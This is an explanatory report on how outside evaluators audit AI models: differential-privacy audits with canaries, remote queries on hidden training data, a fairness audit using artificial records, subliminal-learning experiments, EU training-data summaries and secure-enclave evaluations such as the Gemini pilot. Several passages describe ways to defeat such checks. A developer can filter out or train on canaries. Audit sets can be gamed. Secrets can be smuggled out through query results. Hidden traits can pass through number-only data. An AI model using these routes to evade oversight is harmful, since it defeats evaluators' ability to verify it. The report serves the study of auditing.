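Detecting smaller errors requires a tight audit, one whose bound is close to the true epsilon. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) describes a program for generating artificial records that added too little noise, so its true epsilon was about twice the claimed value. A white-box audit estimated epsilon at 2.03 when the claim was 1.0, and at 3.92 when the claim was 2.0. A looser audit could have returned a bound below the claim and missed the error.

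Evaluators can tighten an audit by using what is known about the shape of the noise. Gaussian differential privacy, a related definition with a parameter μ, requires that telling whether a record was in the data be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width one whose centres are μ apart. This links the attack's error rates at every threshold, so an evaluator can learn about a large epsilon from errors that are common enough to measure. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), researchers deliberately weakened the noise in a program that claimed an epsilon of 1.27. The basic inequality did not reveal the violation even when the true limit was 2.17. It also missed a program that failed to draw its noise at random, a fault that the Gaussian definition detected.

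A many-run audit doesn't require the private training data. The guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset, so an evaluator can run the developer's training program on public data, and one violation is enough to refute the claim. But the result applies only to the program, so the evaluator has to establish separately that this program produced the model in use. That is easier when outsiders can verify the software, as with Google's newest keyboard training.

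### One run with many canaries

Nobody can retrain a large language model a thousand times for an audit. In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues replaced many runs with many canaries in a single run. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*:

1. Prepare m canaries, such as 1,000 images.
2. Choose half of them at random and add those to the training data.
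3. Train one model.
4. Score every canary by how well the model predicts its label.
5. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
6. Count the correct guesses and find the largest epsilon that this count rules out.

The last step works because differential privacy limits how often such guesses can be right. Leaving δ aside, if the evaluator makes r guesses about a model trained with a given epsilon,

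Pr[at least v correct] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v]

The right-hand side is the chance of getting at least v heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% when epsilon is 1. Suppose an evaluator made 100 guesses and got 90 right. That score would be very unlikely if the true epsilon were 1, and the 95% lower bound on epsilon would be about 1.6.

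The developer has to put the evaluator's canaries into the real training data and treat them like any other record. Adding them may make the model slightly worse. If the developer knows the full list, it can train on all of the canaries, including those meant to stay out. The two groups will then look alike and the audit will find nothing.

A developer can also remove canaries without being told which records they are. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter to DP-SGD that drops records the partly trained model finds unusual, as typical canaries are. They proved that the filter leaves the guaranteed epsilon unchanged. With the filter in place, many kinds of published audit gave bounds near zero, and the model was almost as accurate as before. Modi and colleagues point out two possibilities, which an evaluator who sees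 only the low bound can't tell apart: either the filtered training really is more private than the theory can show, or the audits are missing something.

Canaries that resemble ordinary records would be harder to filter out, but they are less reliable. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports that audits using them can understate leakage, and that their results depend on training settings such as the learning rate and number of steps.

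### How far the bounds fall short

Boglioni and colleagues applied one-run audits to image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, using only the finished model. They compared ordinary images with optimised canaries, whose pixels they had adjusted so that a model would predict the label well if it had trained on the image and badly if not. The table gives average bounds over five runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The bounds come from a later version of the procedure, in which the evaluator guesses which canary of each pair was in the training data.

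| Training and canaries | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary images | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| From scratch, optimised canaries | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary images | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, optimised canaries | 1.21 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The bounds for a theoretical epsilon of 8 ranged from 0.02 to 1.48 across four image datasets and both versions of the procedure. If a developer claimed an epsilon of 1 but added only enough noise for 8, the false claim would usually pass for a model trained from scratch, because even the optimised canaries gave an average bound of 0.73 on such a model.

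Part of the gap may reflect real protection. The theoretical epsilon allows for an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can choose the gradients, and someone who sees only the finished model may learn less. Modi and colleagues note that audits of DP-SGD with the stronger access have come within about 30% of the theoretical value. Audits that see only the finished model have also come close when the evaluator could choose the worst possible starting weights and train many models.

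The rest of the gap comes from weak attacks and limited data. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to predict how well a model would do on each image if it had not been trained on that image, and scored the canaries against that prediction. This raised some bounds on CIFAR-10 as much as threefold, but the highest was only 0.50. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports bounds close to zero at a theoretical epsilon of 1 for all four kinds of canary it compares, with large differences between runs.

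Canaries in the same run can also interfere with each other. Liu and Xiong avoid this by designing artificial canaries that are unrelated to one another and giving the model a separate matching task to learn. They report that their one-run audit matches the best many-run audits without looking inside the model. In its strongest form, though, the audit requires training a model on a special dataset, so like a many-run audit, it tests the developer's program and not a model already in use.

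Other researchers have improved the statistics. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by using the bell-shaped distribution of the canaries' scores without turning them into yes-or-no guesses. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) compares two white-box audits of a flawed version of DP-SGD. The older one-run method detected the flaw only when the claimed epsilon was small, while the newer method detected it at every setting tested.

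### Audits without inserted canaries

Adding canaries to a production system takes a lot of engineering and must be done before the model is trained. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, describe an alternative in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* for records in which only the label is private. For example, an advertiser may know who saw an advertisement, but whether each person clicked on it is private.

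After training, the evaluator flips a coin for each training record. Depending on the result, the attacker sees either the record's real label or a substitute drawn from another model's predictions, and guesses which it is. The other model can be an earlier version of the same system, so the audit takes little compute. If the trained model has memorised labels, the attacker can recognise the real ones. The evaluator then converts the number of correct guesses into a bound on epsilon, as in a one-run audit.

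Kalemaj and colleagues tested four training methods on CIFAR-10. The audit's bounds were 0.43 to 0.90 at a theoretical epsilon of 1, and 1.86 to 2.22 at a theoretical epsilon of 10. Training with no privacy protection gave bounds of 2.13 to 2.53, so the audit could barely distinguish an epsilon of 10 from no guarantee.

The method assumes that nobody can tell real labels from substitutes without using the trained model. If the substitutes are poor, the attacker can spot them for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and the audit will overstate the leakage. The evaluator also needs training records with their true labels. A hospital could supply these for its own patients, but an outside evaluator usually couldn't.

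*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) goes further by auditing a finished model, using one set of records known to be in the training data and another known to be absent. Since nobody assigned the records at random, the two sets may differ in date, topic or style. The same problem undermined many of the membership tests on old and new Wikipedia articles. The audit estimates how much of the membership attack's success comes from these differences and discounts it.

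To do this, the evaluator trains a classifier to predict from a record alone, without the audited model, whether it belongs to the training set. Call its estimate for record x the propensity, π(x). For any record, the evidence of membership then splits into two parts:

log-odds given record and model = ln(π(x)/(1 − π(x))) + evidence from the model

If δ is 0, differential privacy limits the second part to epsilon. The audit accounts for the first part by randomly discarding guesses that were easy to make from the record alone. In the version for Gaussian differential privacy, it keeps every guess about a record with a propensity of 0.5, a quarter of those at 0.8 and about 1% of those at 0.99. It then counts the remaining correct guesses, much as a one-run audit does.

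The researchers tried this on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used text generated by a similar model as the non-members. After 150 passes through the data, the lower bound on μ was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the classifier. Without the correction, it would have been 1.86, because much of the attack's apparent success came from telling real text from generated text.

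If the two sets are too different, the method can't produce a useful bound. When the members were emails from the energy company Enron and the non-members were spam, the classifiers told them apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. The method would probably also fail on WikiMIA, since a simple word-counter could tell its old articles from its new ones.

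The validity of a zero-run audit depends on the propensity estimates, which nobody can fully verify. If the classifier fails to detect a difference between the sets, the audit will attribute that difference to the model. The researchers suggest publishing the classifier and the records so that others can look for missed differences. The audit also needs correct labels for which records were in the training data, and an evaluator who can't read that data may have to assume, for example, that it included an old Wikipedia page.

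### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Most of these audits involve choosing a threshold or a number of guesses, and the bound can depend heavily on that choice. Liu, Boglioni and their co-authors tried multiples of ten for the number of guesses and reported the highest bound, as earlier researchers had done. Kalemaj and colleagues reported the highest bound from 100 settings, though they found similar results when they fixed the number of guesses.

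*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) shows why computing a lower bound at many thresholds and reporting the highest invalidates the bound. A 95% lower bound computed at one threshold, chosen in advance, will exceed the true value at most 5% of the time. The highest of many such bounds will tend to come from the threshold where chance raised the bound most, so it will exceed the true value more than 5% of the time.

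They measured the effect by simulating audits of a mechanism whose true privacy level they knew, 10,000 times for each setting. With 10,000 scores from models trained with the canary and 10,000 from models trained without it, the highest bound exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, when the permitted rate was 5%. The rate rose with more data. In the setting that reached 19.4%, it was 1.8% with 100 scores of each kind and 8.9% with 1,000. A regulator who used this method could wrongly accuse nearly one in five developers whose claims were exactly true.

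This went unnoticed because most audits are so loose that even an inflated bound stays below the theoretical epsilon. Dorseuil and colleagues compare several valid ways to choose a threshold:

- Fix it before seeing any scores. This is simple, but the choice may turn out to be a poor one.
- Choose it on some of the scores and compute the bound on the others, as Tramèr's group did by training extra models. This leaves fewer scores for the bound.
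- Divide the scores into five parts, choose a threshold on one part and compute the bound on the other four, and repeat this for each part. The evaluator may report the highest of the five bounds if each of them uses only a fifth of the permitted error, such as 1% instead of 5%.
- List m thresholds in advance and divide the permitted error by m. The bound then holds for whichever threshold the evaluator picks, but a long list makes it weak.
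- Add a margin to the measured error rates that is wide enough to cover every threshold at once. For n scores and a permitted error of γ, the margin is √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 scores and a permitted error of 5%, the margin in the last method is 4.3 percentage points. The evaluator can never show a false positive rate below that, so the basic inequality can't show an epsilon above about 3.1. The method also doesn't work for one-run audits, because it requires independent scores and all the canaries share one model.

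The researchers then reran published audits and recalculated their bounds. For audits that had picked the best threshold without correcting for that choice, the best valid method gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The table shows some of the results.

| Audit | Theoretical ε | Uncorrected bound | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, many runs | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| White-box, many runs | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
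| White-box, one run | 2 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| White-box, one run | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Finished model, worst-case starting weights, many runs | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Finished model, worst-case starting weights, many runs | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

Selection bias explains only part of the difference, because the valid methods are also more cautious than they need to be. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore regard the uncorrected figures as informative estimates of leakage, but not as certified lower bounds. They recommend the five-part method as a default and warn evaluators to choose a method before seeing the scores, since reporting the best of several valid bounds reintroduces the bias. The corrections prevent false accusations, but they also lower the bounds, which makes real violations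 easier to miss.

### Epsilon and the model's behaviour

Even if a developer's claim is true, evaluators can learn little about how the model behaves from a limit on how much one person's records could have changed it. A program that ignored its training data and produced random weights would have an epsilon of 0, but its model would be useless.

A small epsilon often reduces accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite a 2022 summary of results for models trained on CIFAR-10. With an epsilon of about 1, the best model classified 60% of the images correctly. Accuracy above 80% required an epsilon of about 8, while models trained without differential privacy exceeded 99%.

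The loss of accuracy may be uneven. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise however many records support a pattern, so the noise most easily obscures patterns found in only a few people's records. A model can therefore become less accurate for a small group of patients while its average score barely changes. Modi's filter raises a similar concern, because it may remove unusual but genuine records along with the canaries. The researchers found only a mild effect on minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

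Epsilon doesn't show that a model is safe either, because the protection weakens as more records share a pattern. If ε is 1 for one record, it is 10 for a group of ten, so some results can be about 22,000 times more likely with the group's records than without them. For a group of a thousand, the limit is too high to be useful. If thousands of hospital records understate pain in the same kind of patient, or thousands of messages contain the same insult, the model can learn the pattern without violating its guarantee.

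## Running approved queries on training data the evaluator cannot read

Searching the training data is the most direct way to find a pattern that many records share, such as a repeated insult, and an evaluator can do this without reading the data. In remote querying, the evaluator writes a program, the developer runs it on the real data, and the evaluator receives only an approved result.

### How a remote query works

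OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, tried it with EleutherAI, an AI research group. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the procedure:

1. The developer gives the evaluator mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but contains no real values.
2. The evaluator writes a program and tests it on the mock data.
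3. The developer reviews the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The approved program runs on the real data, on the developer's own machines.
5. The developer checks the result and releases a summary.

The evaluator can write any analysis in Python, so the method isn't limited to keyword searches. But the developer sees the program and therefore knows what the evaluator is looking for. It can also block an embarrassing result when it reviews either the code or the output. An evaluator should at least report how many queries the developer refused.

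### Searching for three biological agents

EleutherAI privately held the test dataset of over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but the rest included a non-public collection from the UK's AI Safety Institute with a lot of information about certain biological agents. The evaluator wanted to know whether a model trained on this data would have had access to dangerous biological knowledge. The search used three common laboratory agents as harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza virus, and RSV, a respiratory virus that is harmless in most adults.

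The search used TF-IDF, a standard way of matching documents to search terms. In its basic form,

score = (times the term appears in the document) × log(all documents / documents containing the term)

With a single search term, the second factor is the same for every document, so the search ranks documents by how often the term appears in them. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released a summary, and the evaluator never saw the documents.

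In the results below, precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search flagged.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search did best on "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways than the others. About nine in ten of the documents flagged for "RSV" were irrelevant. The abbreviation can also mean the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which may account for some of them. Many of the relevant documents the search missed were about laboratory products and reagents.

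The organisers only wanted to know whether the data contained the agents at all. A recall of 0.57 can be enough for that if the search misses documents independently of one another. With ten relevant documents, it would then miss all ten only about once in 5,000 searches. This search's misses were not independent, and it might well have found nothing in a dataset whose only relevant documents were product listings.

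Counting documents is harder, because the evaluator has to correct for both kinds of error:

relevant documents ≈ flagged documents × precision / recall

The errors cancel out for "subtilis", but the raw count is about five and a half times too high for "RSV" and nearly three times too high for "influenza". The organisers could calculate precision and recall only because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator who queries a company's hidden corpus doesn't know which documents are relevant, and mock data can't help because it has none of the real content.

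OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy independently before they run it remotely. They could do this on a public collection they have labelled by hand, but the search's accuracy may differ on the hidden corpus. If relevant documents were ten times rarer there and the search flagged irrelevant ones just as often, a precision of 0.79 would fall to 0.27. Evaluators could check the accuracy on the hidden corpus by reading a random sample of the flagged and unflagged documents. OpenMined suggests that a developer might agree to release small samples, although that means showing evaluators some of the hidden data.

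### Artificial records for a fairness audit

A developer can also make artificial records from its data, send those to the evaluator, and let the evaluator do the calculations. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, propose this for auditing models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. One measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap:

gap = |P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2)|

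The gap depends on who is in each group, which an outside evaluator may not know. The researchers trained a model on Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its true gap between men and women was 0.01. An evaluator who tested the model on people from another state would have misestimated the gap by about 0.13 on average. Under a common rule of thumb, a gap of up to 0.2 is acceptable, and data from any of six states would have led the evaluator to conclude wrongly that the model exceeded that limit.

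In P2NIA, the evaluator names the groups to compare and the number of records it wants. The developer runs its model on some of its own data to produce records that each contain a person's details, the true outcome and the model's decision. The developer then disguises the records and sends them to the evaluator, which calculates the gap between the groups.

The simplest disguise is random noise. A value with k possible settings stays as it is with probability

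p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise changes to one of the other settings. No single record can be trusted, but the evaluator knows p and can correct the totals. If a share q of the noisy records has "yes" in a yes-or-no column, the true share is about (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1). With an epsilon of 1, p is 0.73, so if 40% of the noisy records have "yes", the true share is about 28%.

The other way to disguise the data is to create records of fictional people. The developer counts how often certain values occur together, adds noise to the counts, and generates records that fit the noisy counts. P2NIA always counts the combinations of group, true outcome and model decision, along with the combinations of values in 12 randomly chosen pairs of columns.

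Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested both disguises on two sets of US census data. With an epsilon of 10, the invented records gave much smaller errors than a black-box audit on three measures of fairness, and the noisy records did about as well as that audit or better. The comparison favours P2NIA because the black-box evaluator picked each detail of its test cases at random from all possible values, whereas a real evaluator could use public census tables. An epsilon of 10 offers very little protection, since the noise changes a yes-or-no value only about once in 22,000 records. Estimates became less accurate at lower epsilons, which protect the data better.

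Invented records reliably preserve only the relationships the developer counted. One of the flawed stroke models that Liu and Yang built underestimated risk for women with a particular loss of vision. The invented records would probably not preserve that flaw unless the developer had counted the combination of sex, vision and prediction. The evaluator also can't use invented records to look for memorised text or leaked test questions, because they don't include the original records. The method also works only on tables with fixed columns, which a language model's training text doesn't have.

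The audit also relies on records supplied by the developer being audited. A dishonest developer could label them with a fairer model than the one it sells, or choose records of people whom the real model treats well. Even genuine records make a weak test if the developer knows them before it finishes the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, used a known audit set to build training data that produced a model scoring over 99% on that set but under 30% on fresh data from the same population. They conclude that test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. An evaluator can't be sure of this independence when the developer supplies the test data.

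### Leakage through repeated queries

Two answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. For example, a reviewer might approve a count of the patient notes that mention HIV, and later the same count without patient 4,017, and not notice that the difference shows whether that patient's notes mention HIV. A program can also be written to leak text, for example by encoding a sentence in the decimal places of an average. In the demonstration, the safeguard was EleutherAI's own review of the code and the results, which becomes harder as the programs grow longer and the queries more numerous.

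Differential privacy can limit total leakage, but it makes rare content hard to find. If each person contributed one document, a standard method would add noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to each count, where ε is the privacy budget for that query. Splitting a total budget of 1 equally among 20 queries gives each an ε of 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 28 documents. The search for "subtilis" flagged only about 20 documents, which noise of that size would have hidden.

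P2NIA avoids this problem by releasing data only once. The evaluator can run as many analyses as it likes on the released records without weakening their privacy guarantee. But if it later wants to compare groups that the records don't describe well, the developer has to make a second release, which uses more of the privacy budget.

### No proof that the query used the training data

The evaluator has only the developer's word that the program ran on the data used to train the model. A developer could leave out a legally risky source before running the program. OpenMined lists verifying that the query ran as agreed and on the promised data among the problems it has yet to solve.

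A developer could also run an approved query on the wrong data by accident. Developers filter their data, remove duplicates and use some sources more heavily than others, so the stored files may differ from what the model actually trained on. They also train in stages, and a search of the web text from the first stage would miss the example conversations added later. A secure enclave could show which program ran, and cryptographic proofs can tie a model to a particular dataset.

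### From content to behaviour

Even an accurate search of the right data doesn't show what the model learned from it, and the demonstration didn't involve a model. Training data is often more useful for suggesting what to test, as it was for the teams that found the hidden objective in the auditing game.

A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models can pick up traits from data that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

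1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw away any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named cats more than it had before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that, for comparison, Cloud's group had the original model, which had no trait, generate numbers from the same prompts. The group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. A keyword search could not have found the cats in that training data, because the filter had left only numbers. The teacher's preference must have slightly changed which numbers the teacher chose.

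Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They mostly trained students with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In one Qwen experiment, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3% with a very large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. When they removed this prompt before asking about animals, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

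Nief's group measured how often students named the animal in their answers, but other measures can pick up weaker effects. This matters because subliminal learning would be a minor concern for a model trained in the ordinary way if it needed a small add-on and a matching prompt. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) studies students with all their weights trained, and looks for the trait in the probabilities they assign to different animals. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait, such as owls or the colour crimson. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait. Students of owl-hating teachers never named owls as their favourite in sampled answers, but they gave owls a higher probability than the original model did.

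These experiments show that an evaluator should ask which model wrote any machine-generated training data, as well as what the data contains. None of them shows that a commercial model acquired a harmful trait this way.

### What the European Union's summaries reveal

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training and list the main public datasets, the web crawlers used and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text scraped. The developer must also disclose whether it used its customers' data and name any other AI models on the market whose output it trained on.

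The summary does not have to list individual works or the exact mix of sources, and developers can report the amount of data as one of three very broad ranges. The AI Office, the EU body that enforces the rule, will not check whether a model trained on a particular work. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's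 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, a page run by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries by early December. Another 46 models appeared to need one but had none. The lab had graded 64 of the summaries. Small open projects such as Switzerland's Apertus got the best marks. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

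The summaries can give an evaluator a rough idea of which languages or topics to test more heavily. But as Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, they don't explain why a developer chose its sources. They also don't help outsiders compare how different datasets might affect particular groups of people.

They could also help evaluators look for contamination. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions. An evaluator who knew which version a developer used could search it for test questions, although a match would not prove that the page had survived the developer's filters. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none listed the websites they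 had crawled themselves.

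## Running the evaluation inside secure hardware

An evaluator who queries a model remotely must trust the developer about which program ran on which data, and testing a model on the developer's servers reveals the test questions to the developer. A secure enclave can help with both problems. The developer loads the weights into it, and the evaluator loads the questions. The hardware hides each side's material from the other and signs a statement identifying the software that processed it.

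### Memory encryption and attestation

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) starts with the risks of renting a computer in a data centre. The company that owns the machine could look at the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

Encrypting the enclave's memory deals with the first risk. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key, which it keeps in hardware that no software can read and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so someone who removed the memory or the disk couldn't read what was on it. According to a paper by Anthropic on running models this way, the chip also disables debugging features inside the enclave, so an administrator can't pause the program to inspect it.

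Attestation deals with the second risk. An attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, of exactly which software the enclave is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, which let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The two parties then proceed as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. To measure a layer is to calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the software changes. The layers include the firmware, the operating system and the evaluation program.
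2. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes and a public key that the enclave has just created. Data encrypted with that key can be read only inside this enclave.
3. Each party works out what the hashes should be. This requires reproducible builds, meaning that the same public source code always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and calculate its hashes.
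4. Each party checks the chip's signature and compares every hash with the expected value. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
5. Each party sends its data only if everything matches.

Without reproducible builds, a party would know that the enclave was running some fixed software but not what that software was. A party can have someone it trusts rebuild the software. If several people rebuild it, one honest person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

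Matching hashes show that the software is what the parties expected, but not that it is safe. If it allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report. If it can send messages out, it could send the data too. Enclave operating systems therefore disable remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and restrict outgoing traffic. Somebody also has to read the code and check for other ways the data could get out.

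The parties must still trust the chip's manufacturer. Only Intel and AMD can rebuild the lowest layers of software on their processors, because the source code is secret. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so the operator of a machine can't alter them to target one victim. But the guarantees fail if the manufacturer lets its secrets leak or helps the data centre's owner. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the enclave system on NVIDIA's GPUs as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

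### When both sides have secret code

An enclave can also protect two customers from each other. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short public program that takes both balances, reports whose is larger and deletes them. Both millionaires check the attestation, send their balances and read the answer.

The code used in an evaluation may be secret as well as the data, which makes the evaluation harder. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Each side would then have to approve a program it can't fully read.

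Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side redact parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions on an allowed list. A language model's calculations consist of many small steps, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. Public software libraries contain functions for these steps, and those functions can't send anything over a network. The evaluator can therefore know that the hidden code can't transmit the test questions, even without knowing the order in which it calls these functions. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against the list.

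The allowed list seems to protect the evaluator better than the developer. Hidden inference code can't leak questions if all its output goes to the evaluator. But the evaluator also receives the result of the hidden grading code, and simple arithmetic could be enough to copy some of the weights into that result. The developer would also need limits on the size and form of what leaves the enclave.

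The whole evaluation has seven steps, which the parties carry out using OpenMined's PySyft software:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests the attestation and checks it.
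4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions, which serve the same purpose as the mock data in a remote query.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with redactions if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts use only allowed functions, and decides whether to approve it.
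7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose in advance.

### The Gemini pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's commercial models. Trask and colleagues give the details in their technical report.

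The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first of two sets of tests, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, says it has over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second set with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

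AVERI's test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100 GPU. Google sent the weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

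The announcement and the paper report that the evaluations took place, but neither gives Gemini's score on either set of prompts, so readers can't tell how safely the model behaved. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. If they did this outside the enclave, as the paper's description suggests, the attestation would not cover the grading. The paper also says that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA.

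Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. Gemini's inference code relied on Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to the allowed list, and it knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders couldn't reproduce individual builds of the operating system, because Google's private signing keys go into each one, but the operating system's source code is public and outsiders have validated its build process. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

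These shortcomings matter more in combination, because they all increase the evaluators' reliance on the company whose model they were testing.

| What the evaluators had to trust | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| The chips' secrets and closed firmware | Intel and NVIDIA |
| The machine and the building it stood in | Google |
| The build of the operating system | Google |
| The signing and checking of the attestation | Google |
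| The inference code that AVERI could not inspect | Google |

The pilot still protects well against accidents, because Google DeepMind's staff had no readable copy of the prompts that could later end up in training data. It protects less well against a developer determined to read the prompts. An evaluator worried about this could ask for a different cloud company, an independent attestation service and inference code made only of public functions, but the developer would then have to send its weights to someone else's machines.

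Trask and colleagues say that people's time was a bigger obstacle than computing, mainly because of legal agreements and code review. An earlier pilot, in 2024, had also suggested this. Staff from Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined tried the procedure with stand-ins for secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that time.

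The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, and services from Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so neither party to the test controlled the machine. But the evaluator could see the model's entire design, which wouldn't be acceptable for a commercial model. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the padlock browsers show for secure websites. A simpler display would save time, but somebody would still have to read the code before approving it.

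### Carrying the result over to the public's model

Neither pilot's procedure includes a way for a member of the public to check that a chatbot is the model the evaluators tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend attestation to everyday use. Their system has three stages:

- In the optional first stage, an enclave makes a smaller copy of the model by storing its weights less precisely, and attests that the copy came from the original.
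- In the second, an enclave runs the audit. It publishes an attestation that links the hash of the model and the hash of the test to the result.
- In the third, the public's model also runs in an enclave, which refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the one in the published attestations. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result.

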